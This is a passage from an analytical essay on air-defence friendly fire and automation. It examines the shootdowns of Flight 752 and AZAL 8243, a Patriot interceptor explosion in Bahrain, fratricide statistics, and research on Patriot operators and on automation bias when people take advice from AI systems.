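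The airliner's transponder was working, but the launcher may have been unable to use it. The team could not establish whether this launcher had IFF equipment. Russian IFF equipment can use a different radio band from civilian transponders, and if this launcher's did, no airliner could have replied to it. The Tor-M1 also has a television camera that might have shown the aircraft's flashing lights in the dark. Iran has not disclosed whether the operator used the camera.

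In the published accounts, the operator classified the target himself. There is no evidence that the software labelled it a missile, as Patriot's software did with the Tornado in 2003. The system gave a misleading direction because people had set it up incorrectly, and it could not easily distinguish an airliner from a cruise missile on its own. Without the launcher's recordings, nobody outside Iran can check whether it also gave the operator a misleading threat warning.

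#### Forty-three seconds

Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide, but the timeline in Canada's review, which relies on Iranian data, shows a longer interval. The operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56, tried to report it at 06:14:19 and fired at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after detection and 20 seconds after the attempted report. Hajizadeh may have meant only the last part of the decision, but the operator had some time to check what he was seeing.

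Iran's procedures did not allow an operator to fire if he could not reach the coordination centre. This was a sensible safeguard, since it meant that the operator should not fire at the airliner if the link failed. But if Iran's account is right, the launcher could fire without the centre's approval, so the safeguard depended entirely on the operator following the rule.

He fired again 30 seconds after the first launch, having seen the target continue on its path. The Canadian team's experts thought he could probably have stopped the second missile by cutting off its radar guidance, but there is no sign that he tried. The airliner was already badly damaged, so stopping the second missile might not have saved it.

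#### Who could have noticed

Four other airliners left the airport between the launcher's reported move and Flight 752's departure. If the launcher was operating, each should have appeared to come from the direction of Iraq. The Canadian team reasoned that the operator would have asked his commanders about them, and that the commanders should have noticed that the directions he reported were wrong.

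If the radar was on standby until 06:07, as Iran claims, the operator would have had none of those opportunities, because Flight 752 would have been the first departure he saw on the misaligned display. That would also explain why he did not fire at the earlier flights. But Iran has not explained why a crew expecting an attack would switch off its radar, and FlightGlobal noted that the Iranian inquiry gave no reason for the change of mode minutes before take-off. Canada's version fits the high alert better, although the Canadian team inferred the conversations between the operator and his commanders from Iran's stated procedures and did not publish a record of them.

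Part of the air-defence organisation knew about the flight. Under a procedure introduced that night, the military had to approve each departure, and it cleared Flight 752 to start its engines about 20 minutes before the operator fired. Iran has not shown whether anyone passed that information to the launcher's crew.

Senior officials had also kept the airspace over Tehran open without warning airlines. Since midnight, 21 flights had landed at the airport and nine had left, so an unidentified track nearby was much more likely to be an airliner than a missile. Iran's military nevertheless rated the risk of misidentifying a departing flight as low. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mistaken Identity*, the final Iranian report attributed the failure of Iran's precautions to "an unanticipated error in threat identifications". Canada considered the danger foreseeable, partly because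 Iran had lost Iran Air 655 in a similar way.

Canada lost 55 citizens, so it was not a neutral observer, and outsiders cannot check its classified evidence. But its criticism of the open airspace does not depend on that evidence, because closing the airspace would have kept Flight 752 on the ground regardless of what happened inside the launcher. Iran also lost credibility because officials denied a missile strike for three days and workers cleared wreckage before foreign investigators could examine it.

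### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 with 67 people aboard was approaching Grozny, in southern Russia, when something struck it twice in quick succession. It crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, and 29 people survived. Kazakhstan's Transport Ministry found damage consistent with a missile strike but at first attributed it only to "external objects", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakh investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025).

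A year later, the ministry's interim report stated that the damage was "presumably caused by the impact of warhead elements", but investigators could not determine the warhead's origin, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The finding is good evidence that a weapon hit the aircraft, but it does not identify the launcher or explain why it fired.

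The Kremlin first blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). Within days, it said that Russian air defences had been repelling Ukrainian drones around Grozny at the time, which suggests that they were protecting the city. In April 2026, the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement with compensation, according to Петрова's *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL* (2026) in the Russian magazine Profil.

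News outlets differ in how they describe the cause that Russia now accepts for the AZAL plane crash. Вести.UZ's *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026), a report from Uzbekistan, attributes the crash to the accidental triggering of an air-defence system. A summary in daryo's *Full Video of AZAL Plane Crash Released* refers to a 2026 statement about an "unintentional action" by Russia's defence system.

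The diplomatic wording leaves the cause unclear. "Accidental triggering" could mean that the weapon fired without anyone ordering it to, while "unintentional action" could equally describe a crew that deliberately fired at what it thought was a drone. These explanations would call for different remedies, such as a technical safeguard against unwanted launches or a better way to identify aircraft.

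The only detailed claim about human decisions comes from an anonymous letter and audio recordings that the Azerbaijani news site Minval published in July 2025. Minval said they showed that the Russian military had ordered the strike. The letter also mentioned faulty communications equipment, according to MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025). Nobody has publicly verified the material. If it is genuine, a person ordered the shot, and poor communications may have kept them from learning that the target was an airliner.

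Kazakhstan's commission continued its technical investigation after Russia and Azerbaijan settled the matter politically, and it was still working on 1 May 2026, according to Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation* (2026). The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* reported that the commission includes Russian representatives. Russia could therefore supply the missing launcher records, but it also has an interest in how the commission describes the shot.

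### The explosion in Bahrain

Before dawn on 9 March 2026, ten days into the American and Israeli war with Iran, an explosion damaged about 60 homes in Mahazza, a neighbourhood on Bahrain's Sitra island. It injured 32 people, including a two-month-old baby, and four were in critical condition, according to the monitoring group Airwars (2026). Iran was attacking the island's oil refinery that night.

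US Central Command announced that an Iranian drone had struck the neighbourhood and called reports of a failed Patriot a lie. Twelve days later, Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved, but said it had intercepted a drone in the air and prevented a strike that would have killed many people (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026, *Exclusive-Bahrain cites Patriot interception in March 9 Iranian drone incident*). The two accounts conflict, because a drone destroyed in the air did not go on to strike the neighbourhood.

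#### Reconstructing the flight

Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026), researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, used a video of the launch to reconstruct the interceptor's path in *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. They traced the video to Riffa, about seven kilometres from Mahazza. The video shows the steep smoke trail of one interceptor, then a second interceptor flying much lower. The second angles down and disappears behind a building, and a flash follows 1.3 seconds later.

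The researchers used the building to estimate the interceptor's height. Its roof was about 170 metres from the camera and 6 metres above it, so a line from the camera over the roof rose at 2 degrees. The interceptor was 5.4 to 6.1 km away when it crossed that line, which put it about 190 to 210 metres higher than the camera. After adding the camera's altitude and a small correction for the Earth's curve, the researchers estimated that the interceptor was about 240 metres above sea level and still descending.

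They then compared how far the interceptor would have travelled with the distance to the damage. At 1.1 to 1.3 km per second, it would have covered 1.4 to 1.7 km between disappearing and the flash. The damaged area was 1.0 to 1.7 km beyond the point where it disappeared, depending on which launcher had fired it. The interceptor was therefore probably above the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion.

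The soundtrack is consistent with this. Sound from Mahazza would have taken about 22 seconds to reach the camera, and the video ends 19 seconds after the flash with no audible explosion. The blast must therefore have been more than about 6.4 km away.

The damage on the ground also suggested an explosion in the air. It was spread across several blocks, and satellite images showed no crater. A Shahed-136, the Iranian drone type the researchers considered, normally explodes on impact and would have left a clear point of greatest damage. Fragments pierced a house about 120 metres beyond the main damage area, in the direction the interceptor was flying.

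Lewis and colleagues had moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor was over the neighbourhood when the explosion occurred. The battery's site resembled other American sites in layout and had existed since at least 2009, whereas Bahrain did not operate its own Patriots until 2024. Three outside experts reviewed the analysis for Reuters and found no reason to dispute it, according to the agency's investigation, carried in Dawn as *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (2026).

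#### Four possible causes

The researchers were less certain about why the interceptor exploded there. They considered four explanations.

| Explanation | What failed | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The second of two interceptors malfunctioned | The missile | Its path was much lower than the first one's, but Bahrain denies a malfunction |
| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone | Nothing technical, but the interception took place over homes | Bahrain's account fits, but no drone debris has appeared |
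| The battery fired at a false radar return | The track | The low path is compatible, but there is no direct evidence |
| The interceptor missed, and a drone exploded over the homes | The interception | The drone would have had to explode in the air just as the interceptor passed |

Lewis and colleagues considered a malfunction the most plausible explanation, partly because nobody had found drone debris. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because Reuters and the researchers saw no interceptor fragments either, although the video shows that an interceptor flew there. Bahraini authorities had arrested people for posting videos of attacks during the war, and several people refused to speak to Reuters for fear of reprisals, so debris of either kind could exist without any public image of it.

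The low flight path is better evidence of a malfunction, but the researchers could not rule out that the battery had fired in that direction on purpose. A successful interception therefore remains a serious possibility. Neither government has provided evidence of a drone, and Airwars classifies responsibility for the explosion as contested.

Of these explanations, only the false radar return would be a failure to identify a target, similar to the probable false track in the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003. In the others, the battery could have classified its target correctly and the residents would still have been hurt. No public evidence shows who authorised the shot or how much of it was automatic. A crew would have had little time to override it anyway, because the flash came only 11 or 12 seconds after launch.

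### When stopping a threat hurts the people below

An interceptor can carry as much explosive as the drone it is meant to stop. The older PAC-2 missile has an 84 kg warhead, of which roughly 50 kg is explosive, while a Shahed-136 has a 50 kg warhead. The PAC-3's warhead weighs only about a third of a kilogram. Lewis and colleagues thought the damage in Mahazza suggested a PAC-2. But a PAC-3 could also have caused harm, because it might still have carried more than 50 kg of propellant at the time of the flash.

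Bahrain's defence of the interception assumes that the drone would otherwise have hit homes. But the refinery on the same island was under attack, so a drone over Mahazza might have been heading there. Suppose a direct hit on the neighbourhood would have injured 100 people and the interception injured 32. The interception then reduced the expected number of injured residents only if the drone had more than a 32% chance of hitting the neighbourhood. If the drone was heading for the refinery, shooting it down over Mahazza protected an industrial site but injured residents.

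Patriot crews often fire two interceptors at one target, and the second adds to the risk to people on the ground. If one interceptor in 200 malfunctioned dangerously, the risk would be 0.5% for a single shot and about 1% for a pair. Defence and industry officials told Reuters that Patriot misfires are rare, though one missile hit a farm in Qatar in 2007. The actual misfire rate is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether a second shot over a city is worth the risk.

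A commander can reduce this harm by placing batteries so that interceptions happen over water or empty land, or by forbidding low shots across populated areas. Both measures have drawbacks. For example, a battery that cannot fire low over homes may let through a drone that is about to hit them.

How often interceptors injure civilians is hard to learn when the first official explanation blames the enemy. Bahrain initially counted all 32 injured people as victims of an Iranian drone, and acknowledged the Patriot's involvement only after Reuters asked about it. Without the video from Riffa, the incident might still be recorded as a drone strike.

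## How often it happens, and what happens without automation

The 2003 war in Iraq is one of the few campaigns with public figures for both how often an air-defence system fired and how often it hit its own side. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, a fratricide rate that Hawley gives as 18%. Michael Vane, the Army general in charge of air-defence training at Fort Bliss, considered that rate unacceptable and asked for the study of Patriot's operators.

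### What the 18% measures

The 18% is the share of US Patriot engagements in which the target was friendly. It depends on how many missiles the enemy fires as well as on how many mistakes Patriot makes. If 198 Iraqi missiles had threatened the defended areas instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 1%, although just as many aircraft would have been lost.

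Other denominators give very different rates for the same two shootdowns.

| Divide by | Number | Rate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagements by US units | 11 | 18% | The chance that a shot was aimed at a friend |
| Days of operation by US fire units | At most 1,200 | At least 1 in 600 | The risk of keeping one battery switched on for a day |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 | The risk to an aircraft on one flight |
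| Possible observations of friendly aircraft | About 2.5 million | Less than 1 in a million | The chance that one sighting led to a shot |

The second row is the Defense Science Board's figure of up to 40 US fire units multiplied by 30 days of war. The last row counts every flight once for each of about 60 American and allied fire units, as if each unit had seen it. Many flights were out of range of most batteries, so the true number could be much lower, but it could also be higher if a radar lost an aircraft and found it again.

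An air force planning its flights needs the rate per sortie, but a crew deciding whether to trust a missile label needs something closer to the 18%. The crew sees only the tracks the system has already picked out. The 18% applies only to a war with few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The fratricide rate is also imprecise. Treating the 11 engagements as independent trials with the same risk gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. They were not really independent, because commanders changed how batteries operated after the first shootdown.

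The record against missiles has the same weakness. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, while the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* claimed that all nine interceptions destroyed their targets. Even nine successes in nine attempts could come from a system with a true success rate as low as 66%. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight, as Iraq's Scuds had in 1991. The count also leaves out Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles, which Patriot did not stop.

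The two official accounts disagree on how many batteries took part. The Army reported 41 of its own and 13 from allies, while the board gave a maximum of 40 and 22.

### The cost of holding fire

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The crew had been tracking the jet but did not expect an attack, since Iraq was not at war with the United States and its aircraft regularly flew over the Gulf to attack shipping. The crew never fired in defence. The ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and the chaff launchers were armed only seconds before the first missile struck.

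Switching the gun to automatic would have given Stark a better chance, though no one can say how much better. The ship's superstructure blocked one of its fire-control radars in the direction of the attack, so the crew would have had to turn the ship before using their longer-range missiles.

Stark's crew mistook an attacker for a harmless aircraft. Commanders clarified their orders because of that attack, and less than 14 months after it, the crew of USS Vincennes, operating under the clarified orders, mistook an airliner for an attacker. Giving captains more freedom to fire first makes it less likely that a ship will fail to stop a real attack, but more likely that it will fire on a harmless aircraft. A count of mistaken shots would include the additional shots at harmless aircraft but not the attacks prevented.

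An automated system can also fail to fire. In February 1991, a timing error in Patriot's software caused a battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, to lose track of an incoming Scud. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers, more than nine times as many people as were killed in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

On 30 January 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers a mile in just over five seconds, and Prengaman and colleagues allowed 15 seconds for a human decision. A crew that started to consider the shot at that distance would therefore have been too late. Public accounts do not establish whether the Phalanx was in automatic mode.

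The Gravely incident is better evidence for having the gun ready than for leaving it in automatic mode all the time. The ship was in a known danger area, where its crew had reason to expect missiles. Automatic mode would bring less benefit, and possibly more risk, near a busy airport in peacetime.

### The Red Sea

The fighting against the Houthis produced far more engagements than Patriot had in 2003. In January 2025, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, who commanded the US Navy's surface forces, said that ships had fired 220 missiles and 160 five-inch shells in 380 engagements (*Navy's Fight in Red Sea Used 220 Missiles*, 2025).

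McLane's "engagements" may be the number of rounds fired, because 220 and 160 add up to exactly 380. In that case, the number of targets would be smaller, since crews often fire more than one missile or shell at a target.

Other published totals measure different things:

- TWZ's *Navy Just Revealed Tally Of Surface-To-Air Missiles Fired* reports that Navy ships, aircraft and submarines together engaged more than 400 Houthi drones and missiles from October 2023.
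- The Wilson Center's *Timeline* gives a Pentagon count of more than 190 attacks on Navy or commercial ships in the first eight months. One attack could involve several weapons.
- The destroyer USS Carney alone had 51 engagements in one deployment, according to Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles*.

In the known American fratricide from this period, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets and destroyed one. Two mistaken engagements out of 380 would be a rate of about 0.5%. If ships instead fired an average of two missiles at each target, 220 missiles would mean about 110 missile engagements, and the rate would be closer to 2%.

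Both figures are far below 18%, but they do not show that Aegis ships were better than Patriot at recognising friends. The Houthis launched many more weapons than Iraq did, which lowers the percentage for any given number of mistakes. Many of those weapons were also slow. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres per second takes more than eight minutes to cover 25 km, which gives a crew time to check it in several ways.

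For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft flew near the ships, how often the crews mislabelled them, and which mode each ship was in. The Navy has not published this information, so the Red Sea totals cannot show whether automatic firing made mistakes more or less likely.

### When a pilot chooses the target

Two recent losses suggest that friendly fire is not rare when a person picks the target, and therefore that automatic target selection is not its main cause. Investigators have not published a full account of either loss.

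#### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait shortly after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM) in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). The incident happened during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

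"Air defences" can include fighters as well as missile batteries on the ground. The next day the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that the Journal's sources were three people familiar with initial reports of the incident. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that people who spoke to Air & Space Forces Magazine also believed at least one Kuwaiti fighter had fired.

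The damage gives this account some support. Rogoway (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible*, pointed out that one jet spun to the ground with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. A large ground-launched missile usually does more damage than that. All six crew members survived, which also fits the smaller warheads of air-to-air missiles. If the Kuwaiti pilot used heat-seeking missiles, which need no radar signal, the F-15E crews may have had no warning.

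Rogoway could not independently confirm the report, and Janes called it uncorroborated. Seven months later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets as friendly-fire losses without identifying who fired. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, blamed air-defence operators working with a cluttered radar picture.

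The fighter explanation is more likely, since two sets of press sources support it and it fits the damage. However, both types of jet normally carry IFF, and it was daylight, so the pilot might have been able to recognise an F-15E by sight. Without knowing the range of the shots or what instructions ground controllers gave, we cannot tell whether the pilot ignored these checks, could not make them, or relied on someone else's identification.

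#### The F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026, an American F-16 pilot ejected off the coast of Oman and was rescued. President Trump at first said the aircraft might have been hit or had a fault, while Iran denied responsibility and suggested American friendly fire. The next day, people familiar with the initial review told Gordon (2026), in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran*, that another American fighter was believed to be responsible.

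On 6 December, CENTCOM's preliminary assessment blamed the F-16 crash on "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" after several Iranian drone and missile threats to shipping and American forces (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). An American official also told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). It is still unclear whether a weapon hit the F-16 directly, and CENTCOM has not explained why the other crew fired. The full investigation is continuing.

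#### What the comparison can support

Both losses occurred when friendly jets shared the sky with Iranian drones and missiles. Gettysburg's crew faced a similar mix in the Red Sea, as did the Revolutionary Guards near Tehran, who expected cruise missiles while airliners were taking off. A pilot, a ship's captain or a launcher's crew can choose the wrong target when they expect an attack and have poor information about friendly flights.

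The shootdown of two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994 is stronger evidence, because investigators established who fired and how the mistake arose. Two American F-15 pilots flew past the helicopters to look at them, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters, and shot both down, killing 26 people. Nobody was attacking the pilots, so they did not have to fire within seconds. Abraham (2026) reports in *Iran war* that a review by the US Government Accountability Office found failures of command, communication, coordination and identification.

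These cases show that friendly fire can happen without an automatic weapon, but not that people make such mistakes more often than machines do, because there is no matching count of the times pilots correctly held fire. Pilots also depend on automation. A fighter's radar builds the track, its IFF set sends the query, and the missile steers itself after launch. In 1994, the choice of target was the only step clearly made by a person, and the same was reportedly true over Kuwait.

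### The South African gun accident

On 12 October 2007, a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured more than a dozen others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. Early press reports said a computerised gun had jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and writers on autonomous weapons have often cited the accident as a killing by a robot.

The South African military's inquiry instead blamed a mechanical failure. The soldiers were reportedly operating the gun by hand when it swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns. By that account, no computer had classified the soldiers as a threat, and the shots were not a defence of the gun or its unit.

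Even if the inquiry was wrong and a computer fault moved the gun, the accident would be weak evidence about how self-protection logic fails. A fault in the motors that turn a gun can kill people without any target being misidentified, so better classification criteria, IFF or rules of engagement would not have helped. The relevant protections are mechanical stops that keep a gun from pointing at its own side, and a reliable way to cut off its power or ammunition.

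Counting Lohatla as an automated misidentification would considerably distort a short list of incidents, because its nine deaths are three times the combined total from the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

The Kuwait losses could cause a similar error. New Lines Magazine used them to warn about AI systems and discussed why Patriot's software might have mistaken an F-15 for a ballistic missile. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired, as the press reports suggest, Patriot was not involved, and a researcher who relied on the article could wrongly attribute the three losses to an automated system.

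### What the counts leave out

Incident lists begin with what armed forces disclose. Military Times (2024) built its list of clashes with the Houthis from events that CENTCOM publicly confirmed and additional reporting by journalists. One entry covers 15 drones and missiles that US forces destroyed over a week. Entries like this don't show how many times a ship fired, or whether it fired at anything friendly and missed.

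The known cases overrepresent mistakes that ended in a crash, because a destroyed jet is hard to hide, while a missile that misses a friendly aircraft may never become public. The second F/A-18 near Gettysburg appears in the record partly because the same ship had destroyed another jet minutes earlier, which led to an investigation. Cases where a crew checked an unidentified airliner again and correctly held fire also go unannounced.

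Lists can also omit accidents when a government blames the enemy, as Bahrain at first did. Classification may hide others. The Congressional Research Service warned that secrecy, continuing combat and disputes over who was responsible could change its count of 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war with Iran.

The rate of friendly fire also depends on whether one counts aircraft or incidents. Friendly forces brought down four of the five American F-15Es and F-16s known to have been destroyed in that war, but three of the four fell in one incident. After the F-16 was lost, the Pentagon's spokesman announced that the department would replace "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", so anyone searching official records will have to look for both terms.

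A list of mistaken shots can't show whether automatic or human firing is more error-prone without the total number of shots fired in each mode. Suppose the list contains three mistaken shots by weapons in automatic mode and three by people. If the automatic weapons fired 1,000 times and the people 100 times, people were ten times as likely to make a mistake per shot. Reversing those totals would reverse the result. Public records rarely include the number of engagements in each mode.

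More openness would help, but some questions would still take decades to answer from combat alone. If a system completes n independent engagements without hitting a friend, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Carney had 51 engagements with no known fratricide, so its true rate could be almost 6%. Showing that a new version of Patriot hits friends in fewer than 1% of engagements would take about 300 engagements without hitting one, and US units had only 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war.

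## Whether operators can overrule the system

Armed forces rely on operators to catch an automated weapon's mistakes. Public records rarely include cases where a crew correctly refused to fire, so most of the evidence on how well this works comes from studies of Patriot crews and experiments in which people receive automated advice.

The designers of SSDS, the American ship-defence system, allowed more errors in semi-automatic mode because they expected operators to catch them. Under the limits they set, that mode is as safe as automatic mode only if operators reject 90% of the wrong recommendations to fire the gun and 99% of the wrong recommendations to launch a missile.

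### The Patriot Vigilance project

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane asked the US Army Research Laboratory to study Patriot's operators, complaining of their "lack of vigilance" and "absolute trust in automation". He wanted to know how the air-defence branch had reached a point where accidents like the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, not to have the shootdowns reconstructed again. Hawley and the project team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and observing crews in training and operations.

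Hawley traced the problem to decisions made long before the war. Designers had automated Patriot's functions without working out what this left for the operators to do or whether people could do it. Over 25 years of upgrades, operators gradually went from controlling engagements to supervising a computer that did so. The Army did not change its training, staffing or testing to match.

The Army also had evidence from a series of operational tests that Patriot misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault in later software. Information about it never reached operator training or the crews' written procedures, so crews continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

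The 1991 Gulf War strengthened that belief. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use automatic mode, but crews used it in 1991 to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came home confident in the system, and it then reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews. Soldiers practised routine drills more than judgement, and units often put inexperienced people in the positions that controlled firing, which Hawley says led to automation bias.

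Hawley warned the Army about this in an unpublished 1992 paper and returned to the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (1994). A technical specialist on the Army's investigation of the shootdowns later told him that the 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

This history makes Hawley well informed but not neutral, since the project confirmed an argument that Hawley had been making for 12 years. The team also had no better-trained crews to compare with those of 2003, so it could not measure how much the training gaps mattered.

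Misplaced trust also explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed the system's incorrect label. According to Hawley, the tactical director in the F/A-18 case mispredicted what the system would do next, which a person can do without trusting it too much.

### What the Army changed

In October 2004, the project team's main recommendations were that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers rather than software made the final decision to fire, and that it develop crews with more expertise.

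A software upgrade called Post-Deployment Build 6 addressed many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. The Army also tried out a new battalion-level Fire Coordination Center, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. It would move the firing decision from the two operators in a battery's control van to a larger team with more information. But a larger team does not guarantee a better check. Vincennes had a full combat information center, and on the night Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18, the strike group's watch captain went almost five minutes without giving a stop order.

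In the 2006 test of the upgrade, crews still shot at friendly aircraft far too often, and the conditions that had led to such mistakes in Iraq recurred, including lost tracks and failed network connections. But the crews had completed their training events without reaching the required performance, and Hawley acknowledges that inadequate preparation undermines the validity of a test. The results were a good reason not to trust that combination of software and crews, but they could not establish whether the new centre would work with well-trained staff.

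The Army's rules made equipment faults easier to correct than training faults. After a test, the manager of an equipment programme had to produce a plan for fixing any defects. Evaluators could report a problem to the commands responsible for training, but could not require those commands to produce a plan. Hawley says the request to release the new software mostly ignored the human problems found in the test.

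Ten years later, Hawley reviewed what had changed:

| Area | Situation in 2017 | Hawley's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the software | The Army accepted that it could be wrong | Perhaps the most important change |
| Training content | Trainees practised incidents like those of 2003 and learned to query a classification | Mostly additions to an old curriculum |
| Training time | No substantial increase | Too short for such a complex job |
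| Staffing | Operators still moved on after a short time in the role | They left before becoming truly proficient |
| Permission to fire | The Air Force still had to authorise Patriot shots | Often too slow against ballistic missiles |

Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially in unscripted situations that crews had not practised. Hawley had come to doubt that training could solve the problem at all, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation". But Hawley gives no error rates from the later tests, and the assessment is now almost ten years old, so it is weak evidence about today's crews.

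### Attention and trust in the laboratory

Vane described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, when radar operators missed signals during long watches. In a British experiment, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. A Patriot crew keeps watch for much longer, and real attacks are far rarer than Mackworth's signals.

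Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, warn that automation can leave supervisors with too little to do to stay alert, or with more than they can handle. An air-defence operator may go from having too little to do to having too much within seconds.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when an automated aid is wrong. Students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an aid and some without, and the instruments were always accurate. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the instruments contradicted it.

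An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation in semi-automatic mode makes what psychologists call an error of commission. Failing to intervene in automatic mode is closer to an error of omission, because the operator has to notice a problem and step in without a prompt.

A more accurate machine can leave its operators less prepared for its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more errors of this kind with a consistently highly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, its operators get little practice at recognising when it is wrong. This supports Hawley's view that training should include difficult and misleading cases, since crews will seldom meet them on a normal watch.

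### The Navy's research after Vincennes

The crew of Vincennes believed one another's false reports while Aegis held the correct data. To study this problem, the US Navy began a research programme in 1990 called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS).

In one TADMUS experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty ran five-person teams, mostly naval officers, through simulated air-defence scenarios. Some teams first learned to notice signs of stress in one another and to pass on information before being asked. In one version of the training, the leader also gave the team regular short summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better than they had before the training, and better than a control group.

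Researchers in the programme also built a prototype display for senior officers. It plotted a track's past movements and listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat.

Both ideas would have suited Vincennes, where the display would have shown the officers that the airliner was climbing and a regular summary would have given someone a chance to correct the report that it was descending. The training might also have helped on Gettysburg, where investigators found that people did not challenge mistakes firmly enough. But a simulator cannot make a team believe it is about to be hit. With either remedy, the isolated Patriot crew of 2003 still would not have known that a Tornado was on its way home, because nobody at the battery had that information.

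### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds.

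In most rounds, participants then received advice from what they were told was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct, and also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most, with a 25% predicted chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 20% for people with the least background in AI and 16% for people with the most. Confidence in their own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice about 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

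Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a system that has had some training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who takes AI advice than about how often a competent operator would make an error by following it.

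In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Measure | West Point cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
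| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

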